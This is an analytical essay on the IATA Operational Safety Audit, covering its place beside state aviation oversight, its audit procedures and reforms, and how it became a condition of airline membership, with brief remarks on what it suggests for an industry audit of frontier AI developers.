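# The IATA Operational Safety Audit: an industry-run complement to state aviation oversight, and what it suggests for AI

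## Who checks that an airline is safe

The IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) is a recurring safety audit of airlines, run since 2003 by their own trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA). Governments checked airlines long before then and still do. An airline needs a licence from a state before it may sell flights, and that state's inspectors should keep monitoring it for as long as it operates. The industry audit has no legal force of its own, but IATA requires it for membership, and many national regulators draw on its results. The way governments divide up their work helps explain why airlines wanted another check.

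### How states divide the work

International aviation is based on the *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*, a treaty that governments signed on 7 December 1944. Under the treaty, every state controls the airspace above its territory, so an airline that wants to run a scheduled service to another country needs that country's permission, and the country may attach terms. With no common standards, an airline flying to forty countries could have faced forty rulebooks. To avoid this, the treaty set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, whose Council adopts common standards on crew licensing, airworthiness, air traffic control and other safety matters.

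ICAO writes standards but does not license anyone. The state that registers an aircraft certifies it as airworthy and licenses its crew. Other states must recognise those certificates and licences as long as the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

The 1944 text deals with aircraft and crews. ICAO's later, detailed standards introduced a licence for the airline itself, the air operator certificate. A state grants it to an airline that wants to carry passengers or cargo commercially, after determining that the airline has the people, procedures and equipment to do so safely. State oversight means this licensing, the inspections that follow, and the power to enforce the rules, up to taking the certificate away.

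A state that finds an ICAO standard impracticable may depart from it if it notifies ICAO, which then informs the other states. This procedure covers only the differences a state reports, so it does little about a state with a good aviation law but hardly any inspectors. Other governments can protect themselves to some extent. They can refuse an airline entry, and the Chicago Convention allows their officials to search a foreign aircraft when it lands or departs and to inspect its documents. But inspecting one aircraft is a poor way to find out whether a distant aviation authority does its job. Programmes that examine the authorities themselves began only in the 1990s.

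### Checks on the states themselves

ICAO's own programme dates from 1997, when its member states agreed to audits of their oversight, according to *A New Approach* (Donoghue, 2010). The auditors look for eight "critical elements", including an aviation law, qualified inspectors, a proper licensing process, continuing surveillance and a way to resolve safety problems. If a state cannot show that it complies, ICAO issues a finding and later checks whether the state has corrected the problem. For the most serious failures, it issues a "significant safety concern". Thailand received one in 2015 after reportedly meeting only 21 of 100 criteria, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. ICAO cannot ground a country's airlines, and other governments decide what such a warning means for the flights they admit.

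ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, gives an average score of 68.67 per cent for "effective implementation", a measure of how far the states it examined satisfied its standard questions. Surveillance of licence holders scored 63.07 per cent, and the resolution of safety issues scored 57.14 per cent, the lowest of the eight elements of oversight. This is not very surprising, because a parliament can pass an aviation law once, but a state has to pay and retain inspectors every year. The figures cover only the states that ICAO examined in those three years, so they are not quite a world average. Ten planned activities were postponed at the request of states.

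The United States set up a separate check in 1992, after the crash of a Colombian airliner on Long Island raised questions about how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) watched foreign airlines. Under the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, American inspectors judge a foreign authority against the same eight elements if that country's airlines fly to the United States or code-share with a US airline. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* sets out two ratings: Category 1 for an authority that oversees its airlines to ICAO's standards, and Category 2 for one that does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US flights under closer surveillance but may not add to them, and airlines without such flights may not start any. There is an exception for a wet lease, in which an airline hires another carrier's aircraft and crew, if that carrier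 comes from a properly supervised country. Bangladesh and a group of six Eastern Caribbean states that share one authority were in Category 2 on the list in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

The European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, which dates from 2006, names the airlines that may not fly to, from or over EU territory, or may do so only under restrictions. The Commission can ban a single airline for its own shortcomings, or all the airlines of a state whose aviation authority fails to oversee them properly. The list also includes airlines that do not fly to Europe, to warn travellers who might use them elsewhere.

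In June 2026 the EU Air Safety List held 154 banned airlines. Suleiman (2026), in *These are all the carriers banned from flying in Europe*, attributes 126 of the bans to weak authorities in 16 countries and counts another 22 airlines from Russia. The other six were banned individually. One of them, Air Express Algeria, was added after EU experts found faults in the airline's own compliance, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Although the list names airlines, more than four-fifths of the bans therefore reflect judgements about governments' safety oversight.

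The same update lifted a twenty-year ban on all airlines from Kyrgyzstan. The Commission credits the country's progress in oversight, and argues that the threat of listing pushes states to improve. Some of the progress seems to have come from having fewer airlines to oversee. *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (ch-aviation, 2026) reports that the Kyrgyz authority had suspended the operator certificates of five airlines, which left seven. Even if the ban did push Kyrgyzstan to improve, it took a long time. American and European checks also don't always reach the same result. The FAA had Suriname in Category 1 in April 2025, while the EU bans all the airlines that Suriname certifies.

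### What an airline needs to know about its partner

Suppose a traveller in Chicago buys a ticket from an American airline to a provincial city in Asia. The American airline flies the long leg, and a local partner flies the last one under both airlines' flight numbers. Selling seats under one airline's number on a flight that another airline operates is called code-sharing. If the partner's aircraft crashes, some passengers will have thought they had bought a seat from the American airline, and the American airline's managers will have to explain what they knew about the partner.

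They would have learned less from government checks than one might expect. A Category 1 rating reflects well on the partner's home authority, but the FAA says the programme concerns "a country's ability, not the ability of individual air carriers". A competent authority may supervise airlines of very uneven quality. The partner also holds an air operator certificate, but so does every licensed airline in the country, including the worst. American inspectors can examine aircraft that land in the United States, but that doesn't help if the partner's fleet never leaves Asia.

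Governments examine individual airlines as well as states and single aircraft. The EU bans some airlines, and its aviation safety agency separately authorises the foreign airlines that fly into the Union. But the ban list records only failures, so an airline may be absent from it because EU experts looked and were satisfied, or because they never had reason to look. The authorisation covers only airlines that serve Europe, and many code-share partners do not fly there.

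An airline can send its own auditors to the partner, but the number of inspections grows quickly. If twenty airlines all sell seats on one another's flights and each inspects every partner, they need 380 inspections, and each airline has to receive nineteen separate teams asking much the same questions. If they all accept a single audit of each airline, they need only twenty. The saving grows with every airline that joins, so airlines have a commercial reason to agree on one audit, independent of what any regulator demands.

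### IATA and its audit

IATA was a natural place to organise this. Airlines founded it in Havana in April 1945, a few months after the Chicago conference, and much of its work since has been to make airlines' systems work together. It assigns the two-letter codes in flight numbers, sets common rules for tickets and baggage, and runs the clearing house through which airlines settle what they owe one another. It also lobbies governments for the industry. Its member airlines control it. They vote at an annual general meeting and elect a Board of Governors from airline chief executives, while a director general runs the organisation from day to day. Newcomers often confuse IATA with ICAO, which answers to governments.

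In IOSA, the shared audit, auditors check how an airline manages and controls its operations against the IOSA Standards and Recommended Practices, or ISARPs. If the airline fails to meet a standard, the auditors record a Finding, which it must correct before IATA enters it in the Registry, the public list of airlines whose audit is current. If it fails to meet a recommended practice, they record only an Observation, which it may leave uncorrected. The manual contained 916 standards in June 2026, according to IATA (2026). In May 2026 the Registry listed 449 airlines, of which 94, about a fifth, were not IATA members and so did not need the audit to keep a membership. Their most likely reason for going through it is business with other airlines, since IATA describes the audit as the established standard for code-shares, wet leases and charters.

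People can reasonably be suspicious of the scheme because the organisation that runs the audit belongs to the airlines it audits, is partly funded by their dues, and has little to gain from expelling them. But airlines also have a reason to want unsafe partners identified. When an airline's flight number is on a partner's aircraft and that aircraft crashes, the airline is also harmed. It is hard to tell from incentives alone which of these interests prevails.

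### Adding to the state or standing in for it

For anyone who wants to copy the scheme, how the audit affects state oversight is probably a more important question than whether it makes airlines safer. An industry audit complements state oversight if it adds to what the state does, but substitutes for it if the state does less as a result.

Suppose an authority inspects each of its airlines every year, and one of them passes the industry audit. If the authority keeps inspecting that airline as before and uses the audit report to decide where to look harder, the audit is a complement. If it halves its inspections of that airline and dismisses the inspectors it no longer needs, the audit is a substitute. The authority could also inspect the audited airline less and send the inspectors to a weaker one. The audit would then be a substitute at the audited airline, but oversight across the country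 may well have improved. So when a regulator "relies on" the audit, we can't tell how oversight has changed unless we know what the regulator would have done otherwise and where the spare effort went.

If audits replace state inspections but are just as thorough, passengers lose little. The worry is about states that have few competent inspectors to begin with, and ICAO's surveillance scores suggest there are many of them. Such a state might point to its airlines' place on the Registry and feel less pressure to build its own authority. It would then be relying on IATA, which can remove an airline from the Registry and end its membership but cannot withdraw an air operator certificate or stop an aircraft from taking off.

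The same distinction matters for whether frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, could set up a similar scheme among themselves. IOSA arrived nearly sixty years after the Chicago Convention, when states already licensed airlines, ICAO had standards to borrow from, and governments had begun to audit one another. If IOSA works mainly by supplementing that system, an AI version without a comparable base would be riskier, but its prospects are better if IOSA has worked even where state oversight was weak.

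### What the evidence can settle

IATA's manuals and fact sheets are the best source for what the audit requires, but they come from the audit's owner and cannot show how carefully an auditor worked on a particular day. The historical record can show what pressures led airlines to accept a compulsory audit, and whether governments had to push them. Regulations and agreements establish what an authority may do with an audit report, but not whether its inspectors then make fewer visits, which is what distinguishes a substitute for state oversight from a complement to it.

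Accident statistics are the most direct measure of safety, but they are easy to misread. The airlines on the Registry chose to be there or had to qualify for it, so they may have been richer, better run or better supervised from the start. A lower accident rate among them does not by itself show that the audit lowered it. Accidents are also rare. IATA puts the 2025 rate for registered airlines at just under one per million sectors (single flights from take-off to landing). At that rate, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would have an accident about once a decade, so its record over a few years is almost no evidence of whether its last audit was any good. A meaningful comparison requires large groups of airlines followed over many years.

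Individual cases show some of what the averages hide. If a registered airline comes from a country that the EU has banned, or crashes soon after passing the audit, its case can show that auditors and the state reached different conclusions, and sometimes why. A handful of such cases cannot establish how often this happens. AI has no equivalent of an accident rate per million flights. The available evidence is a short record of outside assessments, including what the assessors could examine inside the companies and what they were free to publish. That record can help readers judge whether a common audit would have anything to build on, but it gives them little basis for judging whether the audit would make the models safer.

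## How the audit works and how it has changed

An IOSA audit covers eight areas of an airline's work: organisation and management, flight operations, operational control and dispatch (planning flights and following them from the ground), aircraft engineering and maintenance, cabin operations, ground handling, cargo, and security. Under the scheme's rules, set out in IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024), an airline meets a standard only if it has both "documented" and "implemented" it. An airline with a written de-icing procedure fails if the ground crew ignores it. It also fails if the crew de-ices well but has no written procedure, presumably because the practice could be lost when those staff leave.

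IATA takes most of the standards from ICAO's detailed rules and its own publications. Where it draws on both American and European regulations, it has to follow the less strict of the two. Jim Anderson, an IATA audit adviser, explained this kind of caution at a 2010 symposium held by US accident investigators, saying that IATA must avoid "a requirement that a large population of the world's airlines can't meet" (Rosenkrans, 2010, *Delving Into IOSA*).

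The audit still goes further than national law in some places. Most aviation authorities did not oversee ground handling at all in 2010, Rosenkrans notes, and US Airways was using the audit to check a safety management system that American rules did not yet require. An airline under a strict authority probably learns little from much of the checklist, but the audit may well be harder to satisfy than a weak authority.

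### From preparation to registration

Preparation takes longer than the audit. IATA's *IOSA Q&A Sessions Brief* (2024) advises airlines to start on the contract at least four months before the renewal period opens, or about ten months before their registration expires. The airline then goes through the checklist, notes where its manuals cover each item, and sends IATA the list and the manuals at least three weeks before the audit. At US Airways, full-time staff spent six to eight months preparing for each audit.

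For a renewal, the auditors read these documents before they travel. ARGUS's *PROS Support Program White Paper* (2024) puts this review two weeks before the visit and warns airlines that auditors will have time to examine their manuals more closely. ARGUS used to carry out IOSA audits and now sells help preparing for them, so it has some interest in alarming airlines, but the point seems right.

US Airways expected five auditors for five days in 2011, or 25 auditor-days. ASQS's *Risk Based IOSA Update 2024* (2024) says the typical visit has since fallen to 20 auditor-days, except for an airline's first audit. IATA's manual sets a minimum of 30 auditor-days for the audit of a single airline, which presumably includes off-site work. The visit must take place at the airline's headquarters or operating base, in a week when the airline is flying. Auditors interview managers and ordinary staff,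 inspect records and watch certain activities, including a normal flight and a simulator session.

For example, standard FLT 2.2.14, which IATA uses as an example on its website, requires an airline to ensure that its flight crew complete familiarisation training with the company. If the training manual describes a suitable course but the records of three recently hired pilots don't show that they took it, the airline has documented the standard but not implemented it. The auditor then records a Finding and the evidence for it, and tries to get the airline to agree before leaving.

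Within a week of the closing meeting, IATA sends the airline a form for each Finding. The two sides have 45 days from the meeting to agree on a plan to correct it. The plan must deal with the root cause, so putting the three pilots through the course would not be enough. If the rostering office had been assigning new pilots to flights without looking at their training records, the airline would have to change how that office works and send evidence of the change. Either the lead auditor, an auditor qualified in flight operations, or an authorised IATA employee checks the evidence and closes the Finding. IATA then reviews the whole report for errors before registering the airline.

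An airline going through its first audit has twelve months to close its Findings. Registration expires 24 months after the audit's closing meeting, so an airline that takes eleven months to close its Findings gets only thirteen months on the Registry before it has to renew.

Renewal is more lenient, because an airline already on the Registry stays there while it makes corrections. The audit may take place up to 180 days before registration expires, so the Registry can include an airline for as long as six months after auditors find serious faults, with no public notice of the faults. An airline that misses the deadline for corrections comes off the Registry unless IATA accepts "extenuating circumstances", which can extend the deadline by up to 120 days, or approves a temporary fix, which can extend it by up to 180. In those cases IATA puts a note beside the airline's name.

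Some audits produce no Findings, and Anderson said in 2010 that others had produced more than 400, a difference he attributed largely to preparation. Nick Lacey, whose company was one of the audit organisations at the time, had seen first audits produce anywhere from zero to more than 200 Findings, and the airline with more than 200 failed to correct them in time. Lacey also described many airlines that had a preparatory visit but never returned for the audit. The Registry has no record of them, which matters for any comparison between the airlines on it and the rest.

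### Between visits

If the number of Findings depends on preparation, an audit every two years may show what an airline can do in one week after months of work, more than how it operates in an ordinary week a year later. IATA addressed this weakness from 2013 with Enhanced IOSA, which required airlines to keep auditing themselves against the ISARPs throughout their registration. The current manual still requires this.

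The airline must also update its profile with IATA every six months and report certain events within 30 days, including accidents, serious incidents, a suspended operator certificate, a ban by a regulator, a merger and financial trouble. IATA can order an extra audit at the airline's expense or suspend its registration in response to such a report or to information from elsewhere.

Self-auditing is limited because the airlines most likely to fall below standard between visits often have poor internal auditors. Colgan Air, a US airline that had a fatal crash in 2009, had been through an IOSA audit two years earlier, and outside auditors had judged its internal evaluation programme ineffective. IATA also cannot remove an airline from the Registry while the airline is formally disputing its removal. The airline stays listed, with a note that there is a dispute, until the dispute procedure ends,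 and that procedure can go to arbitration.

### Who chooses and pays the auditors

For most of the scheme's history, commercial audit organisations, rather than IATA, carried out the audits. IATA accredited these organisations and charged them a fee. There were eight in 2010. An airline chose one and paid it a negotiated price. IATA approved the individual auditors, and IATA-endorsed training companies taught them the method.

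Because airlines chose their auditors, an audit organisation that went easy on an airline could hope to be hired again, and one known for being strict might lose business. IATA's rules of October 2023 include several measures to counter this. From December 2015, an airline could not choose the same organisation for two audits in a row. IATA assigned first audits in rotation, though the airline could turn down one organisation. An organisation could not audit an airline it had advised in the previous two years, but a preparatory visit using IATA's own training material did not count as advice. These rules must have helped, but an airline renewing its registration still chose among firms that wanted its business.

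Airlines no longer choose their auditors. IATA's *Risk-Based IOSA Executive Brief* describes a plan to phase out the audit organisations by the end of 2024 and have IATA engage the auditors directly. Under the manual that took effect in October 2024, only IATA may conduct an IOSA audit. The airline pays IATA the full cost, and IATA trains the auditors and picks the team. An airline may object to one auditor without giving a reason, if it does so at least 90 days ahead, and IATA will try to find a replacement.

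Auditors need solid experience. Someone who audits flight operations must hold an airline transport pilot's licence, have flown larger aircraft for at least five of the past ten years, and have done at least ten aviation audits. Auditors may not examine an airline if they have advised it within the past two years, have a financial interest in it, or have a close relative who works there. The 2023 rules also barred anyone the airline had employed in the past two years. The 2024 list of conflicts of interest doesn't mention former employees, although it ends with a general clause that could cover them.

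IATA has not fully explained why it brought the work in-house. IATA's *IOSA FAQs* (2022) refers to a "strong and sustainable program that is fit for the future", and IATA's *IOSA and the Evolution of Global Aviation Safety Standards* (2024) also mentions long-term sustainability. The executive brief gives a more concrete reason, that auditors engaged directly by IATA will work more uniformly. In the FAQs, IATA says that doing the audits itself creates no conflict of interest, because it uses independent auditors who follow conflict-of-interest rules. IATA's *Risk-based IOSA Newsletter* (2023) adds that the programme is not meant to earn a surplus.

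These answers address an auditor's personal ties and profit, but not the fact that IATA belongs to the airlines. The reform removed a real problem, since auditors no longer need to please a particular airline to win its next contract. But IATA now writes the standards, trains and assigns the auditors, reviews their reports and decides which airlines are registered. A single airline has less influence over its audit than before, but the airlines together have at least as much influence as before over the organisation that runs the audits.

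Much therefore depends on IATA's checks on itself. Its quality assurance staff must work independently of the people who manage the programme. They review a selection of reports, and IATA says they also observe audits on site and investigate complaints. Auditors must pass a test every year. A team can break off an audit if the airline puts obvious pressure on it or denies it access to evidence. IATA also surveys airlines about their experience, and uses the term "customer satisfaction". These surveys may expose a careless auditor, but an airline is unlikely to complain that an auditor missed something.

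There are fewer outside checks. The programme has an ISO 9001 certificate, which shows that its management is orderly but not that any particular audit was thorough. The manual also allows outside bodies to review the management system if they can show a need to. An FAA official said at the 2010 symposium that the agency assessed every code-share audit under the scheme and audited IATA as well. The FAA's checks are probably the most valuable of these, because the agency does not answer to the airlines. They matter more now that there are no separate audit organisations for IATA to supervise.

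### Who may read the report

The audited airline owns the report. IATA keeps it, along with at least the two previous reports, and shows it to another airline only if the owner agrees and the reader signs a non-disclosure agreement. IATA refuses access to anyone who might be legally required to publish it. An airline may give a copy to its own regulator where national law provides for that. A regulator that asks IATA for the report must give a reason and have the airline's consent, so what regulators see depends a good deal on the airline.

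The public can see an airline's name on the Registry and any note IATA has added, but not how many Findings there were or what they concerned. An airline that had none therefore looks the same as one that had 400 and corrected them. IATA discourages airlines from advertising a clean result because it does not want people to treat zero Findings as the mark of a successful audit. This makes some sense, since an airline that hoped to advertise a clean result would have a reason to hide its problems from the auditors.

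Confidentiality probably makes airlines more candid, and the reports still reach the companies with the most direct use for them. *The future of safety-auditing*, a presentation by Lillywhite for IATA, puts the number of reports exchanged at 4,650. IATA estimated in 2010 that sharing had spared airlines 1,810 audits of one another, and it now puts the total above 6,400.

An airline that uses a partner's report takes on the same responsibility as if it had done the audit itself, and it must keep monitoring the partner afterwards. It decides for itself how much more to do. In 2010 United Airlines used the IOSA reports and sent its own auditors to code-share partners in the years between IOSA audits. British Airways said it might rely entirely on a partner's registration and its own dealings with the company, and never audit it. Airlines, like states, therefore face the question of whether the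 audit adds to other checks or replaces them.

### Risk-based IOSA

The second redesign began in 2022 and addressed a different problem, that a conventional audit covered every applicable standard and recommended practice each time, even those that mattered little to the airline. Rosenkrans counted about 900 of them, with some 2,000 sub-parts. Five auditors working eight hours a day for five days have 200 hours in total, or about thirteen minutes for each of the 900, before subtracting time for meetings and paperwork. In that time an auditor can find the right page in a manual, but often can't check whether anyone follows it.

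Under the risk-based method, IATA ranks each item as high, medium or low priority, first for the whole industry and then for the airline. The second ranking takes account of the airline's type of flying, recent safety events and past audits. IATA's *Risk-based IOSA FAQs* (2023) gives the example of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway. If these become more common worldwide, auditors look closely at the standards meant to prevent them. They may check a minor item less often if the airline has met it several times in a row. Only the auditors see the rankings, so an airline cannot prepare just the items that will get the most attention. The shorter checklist applies to renewals, while first audits still cover everything.

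IATA also added a maturity assessment, which rates how well an airline's safety management system and some other important programmes work. In a conventional audit, an airline meets FLT 2.2.14 if it has the familiarisation course and its pilots take it. In a maturity assessment, auditors might also check whether the airline finds out if the course prepares pilots properly, and whether it changes the course when incidents reveal a gap.

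The maturity rating has no pass mark, so an airline that conforms to the standards can renew its registration with a low rating. IATA puts the rating in a separate report for the airline. The manual includes a procedure for partners to obtain the main audit report but none for the maturity report, so a partner may never see what is arguably the more revealing of the two. IATA has suggested that airlines with high ratings might one day go longer between audits. That would give the rating some practical consequence, but it would also give airlines a reason to appear more mature than they are.

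### Twice as many faults on a shorter checklist

IATA carried out 25 risk-based audits in 2023 and 229 in 2025. A two-year cycle for 449 airlines implies about 225 audits a year, so the new method had more or less replaced conventional audits by 2025. According to IATA, the 2025 audits found on average twice as many non-conformities as conventional audits had, even though they checked fewer standards.

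IATA presents this as a success. *Industry Assessment Programs* (2025), its paper for ICAO's Assembly, attributes the increase to "a more effective audit process". IATA had already told airline executives that extra findings might come from better methods and need not mean that an airline had become less safe. IATA does not say so, but if this explanation is right, auditors probably missed many of these faults in earlier audits. Airlines would then have renewed their registration, perhaps several times, while failing standards that they had supposedly met.

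Better targeting alone cannot explain why IATA's risk-based audits find more faults in total. Looking where IATA expects trouble would raise the share of checked standards that an airline fails. But a conventional audit covered the whole list, including the items that the risk-based audit now selects, so with equal care it should have found at least as many faults. Targeting can raise the total only indirectly, by giving auditors more time for each item.

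A more serious objection is that the increase may partly reflect what auditors count. "Non-conformities" includes both Findings and Observations, which an airline may ignore, and IATA has not said how much each contributed to the increase. Auditors may also now record small departures that their predecessors would have resolved informally. IATA has not published the two averages, so a reader cannot tell whether the typical audit went from three non-conformities to six or from thirty to sixty. It is also unclear how serious they were, since a missing paragraph in a manual and an untrained pilot could each count as one.

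The comparison is largely between different years, and some airlines may also have become worse in the meantime or prepared badly for an unfamiliar kind of audit. Because IATA replaced the audit organisations while it was changing the method, it is hard to separate the effect of deeper checking from the effect of auditors who no longer depend on the airline for repeat business.

IATA could narrow this down. It holds the old and new reports, and its rules allow it to publish statistics that do not identify airlines. A breakdown by standard, with Findings and Observations counted separately, would show whether auditors now report more failures on the same items. IATA could also run a stricter test by sending two teams to the same airlines a few weeks apart, one using each method. Until it does one of these, the most likely explanation is that conventional audits missed a fair amount, because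 thirteen minutes per item is so little time to check, but we don't know how much of what they missed was dangerous.

Even an audit that misses faults may have made airlines safer. Lacey thought that preparation was probably its main benefit, and an airline that spends months comparing its manuals and practices with 900 requirements may correct many faults before an auditor arrives. On that view, the scheme works largely because airlines prepare when they expect an audit, and what matters most is whether they feel they have to take part.

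## How the audit became a condition of membership

At first few airlines felt they had to take part. In June 2003 IATA's members resolved that all of them would register by January 2006. But by July 2004, when IATA had 275 members, auditors had completed only 20 audits. IATA then made registration a condition of membership. By April 2009 every remaining member was on the Registry, and 21 airlines had left IATA.

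### Too many audits

*The interaction of private and public regulatory governance* (Mills 2016) reports that by the mid to late 1990s airlines were tired of repeated audits by alliance and code-share partners. The auditors used different standards, so one airline could seldom use another's results. Governments were partly responsible for the repeated audits. Many, including the US government, required their airlines to audit foreign code-share partners (IATA 2004).

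IATA put the cost at more than $3 billion, but sources disagree about what the figure covers. Mills gives it as the cost of redundant audits over the decade. David Learmount, writing in Flight International in 2001, quotes IATA as saying that "over 70,000 audits are performed" at that cost, which seems to include useful audits as well as redundant ones. By 2003 Flight International was reporting $3 billion as the amount the new scheme could save. In April 2009, however, IATA (2009) counted almost 1,200 avoided audits and $71 million saved, about 2 per cent of that amount.

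The old audits were not especially rigorous either. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, sampled audit reports from 2000 to 2004 by the eight US airlines that had to audit foreign partners. It estimated that the airlines' documentation was insufficient for 68 per cent of the faults they had found.

### A weak start

IATA's director general set up an advisory group in February 2001, and seven task forces began to write the standards. They drew on ICAO's rules and on the standards US airlines already used to review code-share partners. The checklist had to be strict enough to replace existing audits and satisfy regulators, but not so expensive that airlines stayed away. IATA's slogan at the time was that every well-managed airline would meet the standards.

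The project nearly lost its designer, Paul Woodburn, IATA's head of safety. Late in 2002 Flight International reported that IATA was cutting budgets by a tenth and would make him redundant in March, four months before the planned launch. By then Woodburn had persuaded large alliance airlines to join a trial. They told IATA that they expected in future to code-share only with registered airlines, so airlines already faced some commercial pressure to join a scheme that IATA still described as voluntary.

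Qatar Airways had the first audit in September 2003. IATA had accredited two organisations to carry out audits, one of which was United Airlines (IATA, 2003). United was also among the airlines with the most to gain, since American carriers had to audit their partners anyway.

Other members saw less benefit in the audit. British Airways, whose chief executive sat on IATA's board, refused to apply. Its head of safety told Learmount that there was "no value for money in it", because the British regulator would not inspect the airline any less in return. Widerøe, a small Norwegian airline, complained that it had paid $600 for a manual that mostly repeated European rules it already followed. The audit itself cost about $150,000, while Woodburn had predicted a year earlier that it would cost at most $60,000. Neither the American nor the European regulator yet accepted the IATA audit in place of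 the audits they required.

By November 2004 the total had reached 34 audits, and IATA (2004) expected 40 by the end of the year. Mills reports 39 for 2004, which is probably the total since the launch. Uptake improved after the FAA agreed in July 2004 to accept the audit for American code-shares. Auditors had completed 75 audits by May 2005 and more than 160 by early 2006.

### From a promise to a penalty

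The 2003 resolution set a deadline but apparently no penalty for missing it. In November 2005, two months before the deadline, IATA's director general, Giovanni Bisignani, told African airlines that only three of them had completed the audit. IATA had 39 African members. In the speech, published by IATA (2005), he said he was "worried and disappointed" and expected the board to extend the deadline "for the last time".

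In December 2005 the board gave members more time but decided that those who missed the new deadlines would lose their membership (IATA, 2005). Flight International's *Self-regulation is the key to bringing nations with a poor safety record* called the step "dramatic and unexpected". It put deaths in airline accidents in 2005 at about 1,200, compared with an annual average of under 800 in the previous five years. European governments were also preparing their list of banned airlines. Bisignani thought blacklists did little for safety and was urging governments to look at the audit instead. The sources don't say that this influenced the board, but IATA's case for the audit would have been weak if many of its own members had not passed it.

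The annual general meeting in Paris approved the rule in June 2006. Aviation Week's *IATA makes IOSA certification condition for membership* reports that it did so "despite plenty of protest, mainly from African carriers", while IATA (2006) says the vote was unanimous. Both may be right, since an airline that objects to the cost or the timetable may still not want to vote against a safety audit.

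Because of these stages, sources date the requirement anywhere from 2003 to 2009. IATA's speeches and releases give 2003, when members made the original commitment; 2006, when they approved the penalty; or 2008, when every member had to be registered by the end of the year. Mills gives 2009, when IATA expelled the last airline under the timetable. June 2006 is the best single date for the rule, although the board had made the decision six months earlier. That decision came before the 2006 ICAO guidance on safety management to which Mills attributes the rule.

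### Who left

Members had to meet three deadlines, and IATA ended the membership of those that failed 90 days after each one. IATA lists the departures by year:

| Deadline | What a member had to do | Expelled | Resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2006 | Sign a contract for an audit | 6 | 0 |
| 31 December 2007 | Complete the audit | 3 | 3 |
| 31 December 2008 | Close all Findings and be on the Registry | 1 | 8 |

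That makes ten expulsions and eleven resignations. Mills gives a total of 23 without listing them, so IATA's 21 is the safer figure. It may still undercount the airlines the rule drove out, because it would miss any that left early for this reason without saying so. Membership fell from 261 in June 2006 to 224 in April 2009, and IATA attributed part of the fall to airlines going out of business.

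Most of the airlines that left remain unnamed. Bisignani described the first six as "very small airlines you probably never heard of", including one from Latin America and a couple from Asia and Russia (FlightGlobal, 2007). All those that had left by February 2009 were small and together carried less than 1 per cent of traffic (FlightGlobal, 2009). Aviation Week's *Twenty-One Carriers Lose Membership Due To Safety Audit, IATA Says* names the last to leave, Aeropostal de Venezuela. IATA had expected the most trouble in Africa, Latin America and Indonesia, but it did not publish a breakdown by region.

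The final deadline may have been less strict than it looked. In February 2009 IATA was still checking the paperwork of 21 members that had not yet left, and Bisignani thought perhaps more than ten would fail. Six weeks later IATA expelled one. The others may have finished their corrections in time, or the reviewers may have given them the benefit of the doubt. IATA has published nothing that shows which happened.

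### Why airlines took the threat seriously

Losing IATA membership does not look very expensive in itself. In a recent brochure, IATA appears to value the airline codes, clearing house and standard ticketing agreement that members get free at between $31,000 and $78,000 in total. Members also get discounts and seats on the committees that write industry standards. These benefits are useful, but an airline would be unlikely to reorganise its maintenance department to keep them.

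Losing partners would cost an airline far more. By late 2004 all three global alliances, Star, Oneworld and SkyTeam, used the audit as their safety standard, and IATA (2023) lists it as a condition of membership in each. An airline that failed the audit could therefore lose the passengers its partners sent it. Rosenkrans reports that United Airlines required registration of every partner that flew in United's colours, but accepted another audit from some other partners whose aircraft lacked the equipment IOSA required. Registration does not guarantee entry to an alliance. SkyTeam still sends auditors from its existing members to examine an applicant, according to its *Airline member requirements*.

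The early expulsions also showed that IATA would enforce the requirement, although the airlines were so small that losing them did the association little harm. IATA never had to decide whether to expel a large airline. British Airways, the most prominent early objector, had evidently changed its mind by 2010, when it was accepting some partners on the basis of their registration.

### Making it easier to comply

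IATA also removed most of the reasons for refusing an audit. It covered its own costs of running the programme and, from 2005, made the standards free to any commercial airline. The price of an audit also fell. In *We Need to Do Even Better*, Bisignani (2006) linked the fall to competition among the audit organisations. By January 2008 the price was roughly $50,000, a third of what it had been in 2003, and Flight International reported that IATA would start paying it for members. IATA budgeted $8 million for this in 2009. The subsidy has since ended, and IATA now offers members a 20 per cent discount, according to its brochure.

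Free audits did little for airlines that could not pass them. In May 2005 IATA launched Partnership for Safety, a programme to prepare airlines for the audit, with $2 million, soon raised to $3 million. According to IATA's *IOSA* (2006), airlines invited to join got free week-long seminars, a trial audit to show where they fell short, and advice on funding improvements. The programme began in Africa and later spread to Latin America and elsewhere.

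Mills says engine and aircraft manufacturers provided the $3 million, but IATA described it at the time as its own money. In November 2006 Bisignani called partners' support disappointing and said Boeing and Pratt & Whitney had given $180,000. IATA says the programme helped 180 airlines, which is less than $17,000 each. That would pay for training and a trial audit, but not for new equipment or more mechanics.

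In Africa, the help and the threat together slowly had some effect. According to Breaking Travel News' *African airlines prep for IOSA deadline*, 25 of IATA's 29 sub-Saharan members had at least begun the process by the end of September 2006, but auditors had visited only six of them.

### Which pressure worked on whom

IATA expected 140 airlines, with about 70 per cent of scheduled international traffic, to be in the audit process by the end of 2005. Nearly all of them must have signed up before the board attached a penalty in December. They signed up after the alliances had adopted the audit and the FAA had accepted it, so commercial reasons were probably enough for most large airlines. But some may have joined because of the original January 2006 deadline, or because IATA had been saying since 2004 that the audit was a condition of membership.

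The smaller airlines took longer. In January 2007, 117 of IATA's 250 members had not had an audit. Auditors completed 230 audits that year, including renewals and audits of non-members, and 38 of them were in December, just before the second deadline. That rush is hard to explain without the threat of expulsion. The threat seems to have mattered most for airlines that had less to gain from partners, though they were also the most likely to need the extra time and help.

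Governments never made the audit compulsory for IATA's members as a group, but US policy encouraged airlines to adopt it. The American requirement that airlines audit their partners created much of the demand for a shared audit, and the FAA's acceptance of that audit made it worth buying. Without the requirement and the FAA's acceptance, IATA would have had to persuade airlines to pay for an audit that replaced few others.

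This history is better evidence about participation than about safety. By early 2006 airlines had corrected more than 5,000 Findings, about 31 per audit. Many airlines therefore made changes, but the count does not show how many accidents those changes prevented. The departures also make it harder to compare safety over time. If the airlines that left were more dangerous than average, IATA's members would have become safer as a group even if no airline had improved. The airlines that left could keep flying on their state licences.

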